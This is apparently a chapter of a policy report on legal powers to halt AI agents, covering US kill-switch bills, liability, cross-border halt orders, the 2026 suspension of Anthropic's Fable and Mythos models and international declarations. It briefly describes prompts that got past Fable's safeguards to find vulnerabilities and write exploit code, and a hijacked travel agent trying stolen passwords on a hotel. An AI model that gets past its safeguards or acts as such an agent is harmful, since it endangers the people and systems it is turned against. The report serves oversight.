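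A self-hosted agent is harder for a government to halt. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home earns far less than $500 million from it, and Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply. A government would have to use its general powers, such as a criminal investigation or a court order.

Perez would therefore let the agency that oversees a system send emergency orders to hosts, companies that run models for others, and the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. These companies would have to remain able to stop an agent and agree on a shutdown plan before anyone deployed it. The response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008, shows why Perez would make this compulsory. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but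 one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Government orders would be too slow and too blunt for small incidents. A more practical rule would require operators above a modest size to publish an address for halt requests, answer them within a set time and record the result. A regulator could then fine an operator that repeatedly ignored well-founded requests, without having to judge each one as it arrived.

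### The case for an official switch

A company loses money when it stops its own product, so it may wait longer than the public would want. Its staff can also misread the danger, as OpenAI's did in June when they decided that a suspicious test run didn't need to be stopped. An official with clear power to order a halt could act before the company's staff had agreed on what to do, and could give the same order to several companies at once. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that safety planning can't rest on voluntary commitments alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

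Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. That seems a strong argument for requiring a working switch, which a company needs even if the government never orders it to use one, but a weaker argument for letting the government decide when to use it.

The best reason for a statutory power may be that governments already improvise. The directive to Anthropic in June was never published, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would require an identified incident and a report to Congress, and a court could review it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law set out a fair and transparent process. However, a new law would secure such a process only if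 it replaced the improvised powers, and the bill leaves them in place.

### Mistakes, politics and people who depend on the system

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a halt, what it would shut off and what would justify it. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the question of who by naming the Secretary and the officials to consult. It also lists the available measures, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown, but gives little guidance on choosing among them. The objection is strongest on what would justify a halt, because the loss-of-control clause could cover almost any unintended behaviour.

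A vague trigger makes honest mistakes more likely. Officials would usually know less about a model than its developer, and would have to decide quickly on incomplete reports. When dangerous agents are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless ones. If an order covers a whole model, one mistaken judgement halts it for every customer.

It also leaves room for political abuse. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and might want to punish an AI company for its politics or for its model's answers to voters. Requiring the Secretary to consult two other presidential appointees does little to prevent that. China's rules show how a power to halt AI can serve purposes other than safety. Regulators there can suspend an AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations, which include failing to deal with illegal content. Perez describes the rules as designed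 to control information.

A halt can be correct and still hurt people who depend on the system. If clinics use a model to sort urgent messages from patients, shutting it down overnight could delay treatment for someone seriously ill. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but a shutdown order itself only has to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary should also have to weigh the harm that the halt would cause.

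Under Perez's proposal, an order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, disturb other users as little as possible, and expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also state what the company must do before restarting, and the company could get a prompt review. The House bill provides for review but has neither an expiry date nor conditions for restarting, so a halt could last until the Secretary or a court lifted it. For hospitals, banks and utilities, Perez would add a duty to keep a minimum service going without AI.

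With those safeguards, there is a fairly strong case for letting officials suspend an account or a pattern of use, because a mistake would affect few people and end within days. Shutting down a model with millions of users calls for stronger safeguards. One option would be to let the Secretary act alone for 24 hours and require a judge's approval after that. A day would usually be long enough to contain an attack, and a president who wanted to silence a company would soon have to justify the order to a judge.

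### Making operators pay for failing to stop

Liability could reach the many operators that these laws leave out. An operator that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to keep a working stop, whatever the size of its model. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand described a simple test of carelessness in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented:

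cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × resulting loss

Suppose the travel company has a 2% chance each year of a runaway agent that causes 4 million euros of damage. The expected loss is 80,000 euros a year. If a tested stop and an engineer on call prevented three quarters of that loss, they would save 60,000 euros a year. If they cost 30,000 euros a year, the company would be negligent to go without them. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they often weigh costs and risks in this way.

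A halt request would also make negligence easier to prove. If the travel company acknowledged the hotel's message at 02:14, it can't claim that it was still unaware of the attack at 03:00. The hotel would still have to show that a working stop would have prevented the later damage, so both sides would need accurate records of when the agent acted.

Lawsuits seldom stop a system while it is causing harm. Only 13 of the 241 stops in Perez's study came from court orders based on private law, such as contract or negligence. Liability therefore has to work mainly by changing what operators do before harm occurs. It has little effect on an operator that nobody can identify, or on a small company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster. Compulsory insurance would help with the second problem, and insurers could insist on seeing the halt mechanism tested.

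The law also limits what victims can claim. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. But they compensate only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A hotel company that lost a weekend's bookings would have to rely on a contract or on ordinary negligence law, and many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

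From 2027 to 2030, Connecticut may approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Participation is voluntary, but the results can serve as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage. If the standards included a shutdown test, a developer would have a reason to pass it before anything went wrong.

Liability for failing to stop can also make operators stop too readily. If the travel company must pay for ignoring a genuine request but owes its customers nothing for obeying a false one, it will halt its agents whenever anybody complains, and a malicious rival could exploit this. A law could avoid the problem by protecting operators that briefly pause an agent in good faith while they check the evidence.

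## What happens when an agent crosses borders?

A halt order binds only the people and companies that the issuing country can reach. The parts of a single agent can easily be in three countries, and its victim in a fourth.

### One agent in four countries

Suppose the travel company is Brazilian, its model comes from an American developer, and the assistant runs on a Japanese cloud company's servers. As before, the assistant has been hijacked and is trying stolen passwords at the hotel in Lisbon. This time the travel company doesn't answer the hotel's halt request, so the hotel calls the Portuguese police. The times in the table are rough estimates.

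| Party | What Portugal can do | Who can order it to stop the agent | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, Portugal | Collect its logs directly | Nobody needs to, since it can block the agent itself | Minutes |
| Operator, Brazil | Ask Brazil for evidence or action | A Brazilian court | Months |
| Model provider, United States | Ask the US to preserve records, then request more | A US court | Days to preserve records, months for the rest |
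| Host, Japan | Order customer data from its EU representative, if it sells services in the EU | A Japanese court | Up to ten days for the data, months for a stop |

The slowest route is mutual legal assistance, in which one country formally asks another to use its powers. The Council of Europe committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, found in 2014 that replies normally took 6 to 24 months. At that pace, a reply would come months after the end of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

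All four countries have joined the Budapest Convention, which also offers a faster procedure. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point through which foreign police can ask it to preserve computer records before anyone deletes them. Since August 2026, EU rules have also let judicial authorities order data directly from companies that offer certain online services in the EU. A company has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency. Both procedures secure evidence but do not stop the agent.

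The quickest remedies are voluntary. The Japanese host can suspend the travel company's server under its terms of service as soon as it accepts the hotel's complaint, and the American developer can cut off the travel company's account. Borders therefore matter most when the host or developer refuses to act, doubts the complaint or doesn't reply. An agent ID could save some time by listing the country where the operator is registered.

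### How a partial ban became a worldwide one

A government can act much faster if the company that controls the model is on its own territory. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

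At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

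CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, so Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

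Sorting users by location would not have worked. An internet address might show where a user is, but the order depended on nationality, so it covered a German living in Ohio but not an American living in Berlin. A developer may also know very little about the people who use its model through another company. If the travel company had used Fable, Anthropic could have recognised the company's account but not each traveller's nationality.

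The order probably covered foreigners inside the United States because American export law has long treated showing them controlled technology as an export. But Perez notes that the government has not stated the order's legal basis.

Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the episode ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The best argument for acting first is that if the bypass had released Mythos's full hacking abilities, foreign attackers could have used them while officials were still investigating.

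Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. It also objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later tests supported its account of the bypass. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

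On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to some US organisations, which were easier to check than hundreds of millions of individual users. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

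The repair improved the safeguards but did not solve the identification problem. A similar order today could have the same effect on any company that doesn't know its users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this.

A credential that proved only a user's citizenship, not her name, would have let Americans keep their access. But it would also make such bans easier to impose. In June the directive cut off American customers too, which gave the government a reason to settle the dispute quickly. If it could exclude foreigners without cutting off its own citizens, it might do so more often and for longer. Companies should probably not collect everyone's nationality just to prepare for another such order.

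### Why a number plate works abroad

A Portuguese car can drive through Switzerland without a Swiss number plate. Under the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, member countries accept one another's registrations for temporary visits. The 1968 convention requires numerals and letters that foreign police can read, a sign showing the country of registration, and a certificate that the driver carries. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1949 convention, so countries don't have to be allies to recognise each other's plates.

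European police can also look up a foreign vehicle's owner through EUCARIS, a network that links national vehicle registers. It passes the query to the country that issued the plate and normally returns an answer in seconds. Each country keeps its own records, so nobody had to build or agree to trust a central database.

Punishing a foreign driver is harder than identifying one. The European Commission estimated that about 40% of cross-border traffic offences in 2019 went unpunished because authorities could not identify the offender or could not enforce the fine.

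Several conditions allowed countries to recognise each other's number plates. The conventions required little information, and each country was responsible for its own official register. Every country also had citizens who wanted to drive abroad. Countries kept control of their own roads, because their police could still stop foreign cars. Insurance dealt with much of the remaining risk. Under the Green Card system, which covers more than 40 countries, a bureau in the country of the accident pays the victim and recovers the money from the visiting driver's insurer.

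Drones don't have a comparable arrangement. A Brazilian who brings a registered drone to Europe must register again in the first EU country where she flies. That registration is valid throughout the EU but not in the United Kingdom. If she takes the drone to the United States, Remote ID rules require her to send the FAA her contact details and the drone's serial number, and to receive confirmation before flying. Remote ID broadcasts are similar in all three places, but there is no agreement to accept one another's registrations.

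Agent IDs could follow the example of cars if countries agreed on a few fields, such as the operator's legal name and country and an address for halt requests. A website in Portugal could then check a Brazilian ID with the Brazilian registrar, and could still refuse the agent even if the ID was valid. A local insurance bureau could pay the hotel for the forty mistaken bookings and recover the money from the operator's insurer in Brazil. That would help the hotel more than a right to sue in a Brazilian court.

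No common format exists yet. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). One of its supporters, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complains that nobody can see agents in American networks or verify who built them. If each country wrote its own standard, agents could end up without a common format, as drones have.

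### Obeying a foreign halt order

Recognising a foreign halt order is a much bigger commitment than recognising a foreign ID, because it lets another government shut down a local business. The EU already accepts something similar for terrorist content. Since June 2022, an authority in one member state has been able to order a host in another to remove such content within an hour. The host's home authority receives a copy of the order and has 72 hours to check it. If the order seriously violates the rules or fundamental rights, the home authority can cancel it, and the host must restore the content.

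The same procedure would suit an agent that is attacking somebody. A Portuguese authority could order a 72-hour pause, and the host's own country could cancel it or let it expire. The EU can use this procedure because its members share laws and a supreme court that interprets them. Portugal, Brazil, Japan and the United States would need a treaty that limited the grounds for a pause to harms they all recognise, such as breaking into computers. Otherwise a government could use the procedure to silence an agent that helped its critics abroad.

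Orders from different countries can also conflict. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from search results worldwide, and a federal court in California then barred the order's enforcement in the United States. Google could still obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. But a host could not obey both orders if Portugal told it to stop an agent that a Brazilian court had ordered it to keep running for a hospital.

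Narrow orders would avoid many of these conflicts. Portugal could require the travel company's agents to stop dealing with Portuguese websites, and leave Brazil to decide whether they may continue elsewhere. An operator can filter its agents' requests by website more easily than Anthropic could sort its users by nationality. A worldwide pause would still make sense during an attack, because a hijacked assistant blocked from Portuguese hotel websites could move on to Spanish ones.

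American states face a domestic version of the same problem. California's experts want the state to be able to order emergency shutdowns, and several leading developers have their headquarters there. But a California order to stop a model everywhere would affect customers in Texas and Japan, and the developer would probably argue that only Congress can regulate commerce so broadly. Federal law also overrides state law, so California could not enforce a shutdown order that conflicted with a lawful federal requirement to keep a model running for the military.

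### Sanctions, distrust and hosts that refuse

A government could also use a halt to put pressure on another country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about half-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on foreign AI agents would be more exposed than one refiner. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown.

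Governments that fear such a cut-off have reason to build their own systems, which makes mutual recognition harder. After Western companies stopped issuing website certificates to many Russian organisations in 2022, Russia created a national issuer, but the main Western browsers don't accept its certificates. They have good reason to be cautious, because a government that controlled an accepted issuer could make false certificates and use them to read private traffic. A dishonest registrar of agent IDs could likewise vouch for a government's hacking agents. Websites should therefore be free to reject an issuer that fails an audit, even if a treaty recognises it.

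Some hosts make a business of ignoring complaints. The companies that connect such a host to the internet may have more influence over it than a court in another country. McColo, a Californian host whose customers included major spammers, went offline in November 2008 when its internet providers disconnected it. Worldwide spam fell by more than half but recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. Agents could move faster, so disconnecting a host would work best if other hosts and model providers were warned which operators to refuse.

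### What governments have promised

None of the main international efforts of autumn 2026 commits anyone to identify AI agents or to halt one at another country's request.

| Effort | On agent IDs | On halting |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November | Nothing | Developers promise to be able to shut down what they control |
| UN Secretary-General's proposed framework, November | Nothing | Nothing specific |
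| UK's proposed Manchester Compact, for 2027 | Nothing | People should be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong |

The Paris Call comes closest. In its text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt any model they run themselves, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. The promise would cover a test like OpenAI's in July, but not open-weight models that other people have downloaded. It also gives outsiders no right to request a shutdown. On borders, governments recognise only that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

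Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris call on 9 November, and the text remained open to other signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch list now has nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Of the four governments in the case of the hijacked assistant, only Japan is on the Dutch list, though the American developer might have signed for itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

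Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission support *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September 2026. Under the proposal, UN members would explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain levels of ability. The institution would have no stated power to stop a dangerous model.

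UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to share more about serious incidents and near misses. That could help investigators recognise the same agent in several countries. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade the United States and China to take part.

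The Manchester Compact could reach more of the countries that matter, because the United Kingdom plans to seek it through the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Brazil and Japan. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) doesn't specify who should be able to "step in", or whether a foreign authority or a victim could. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards could define a common halt message and the contact details an agent ID should carry, and companies could adopt both without waiting for a treaty on halt orders.
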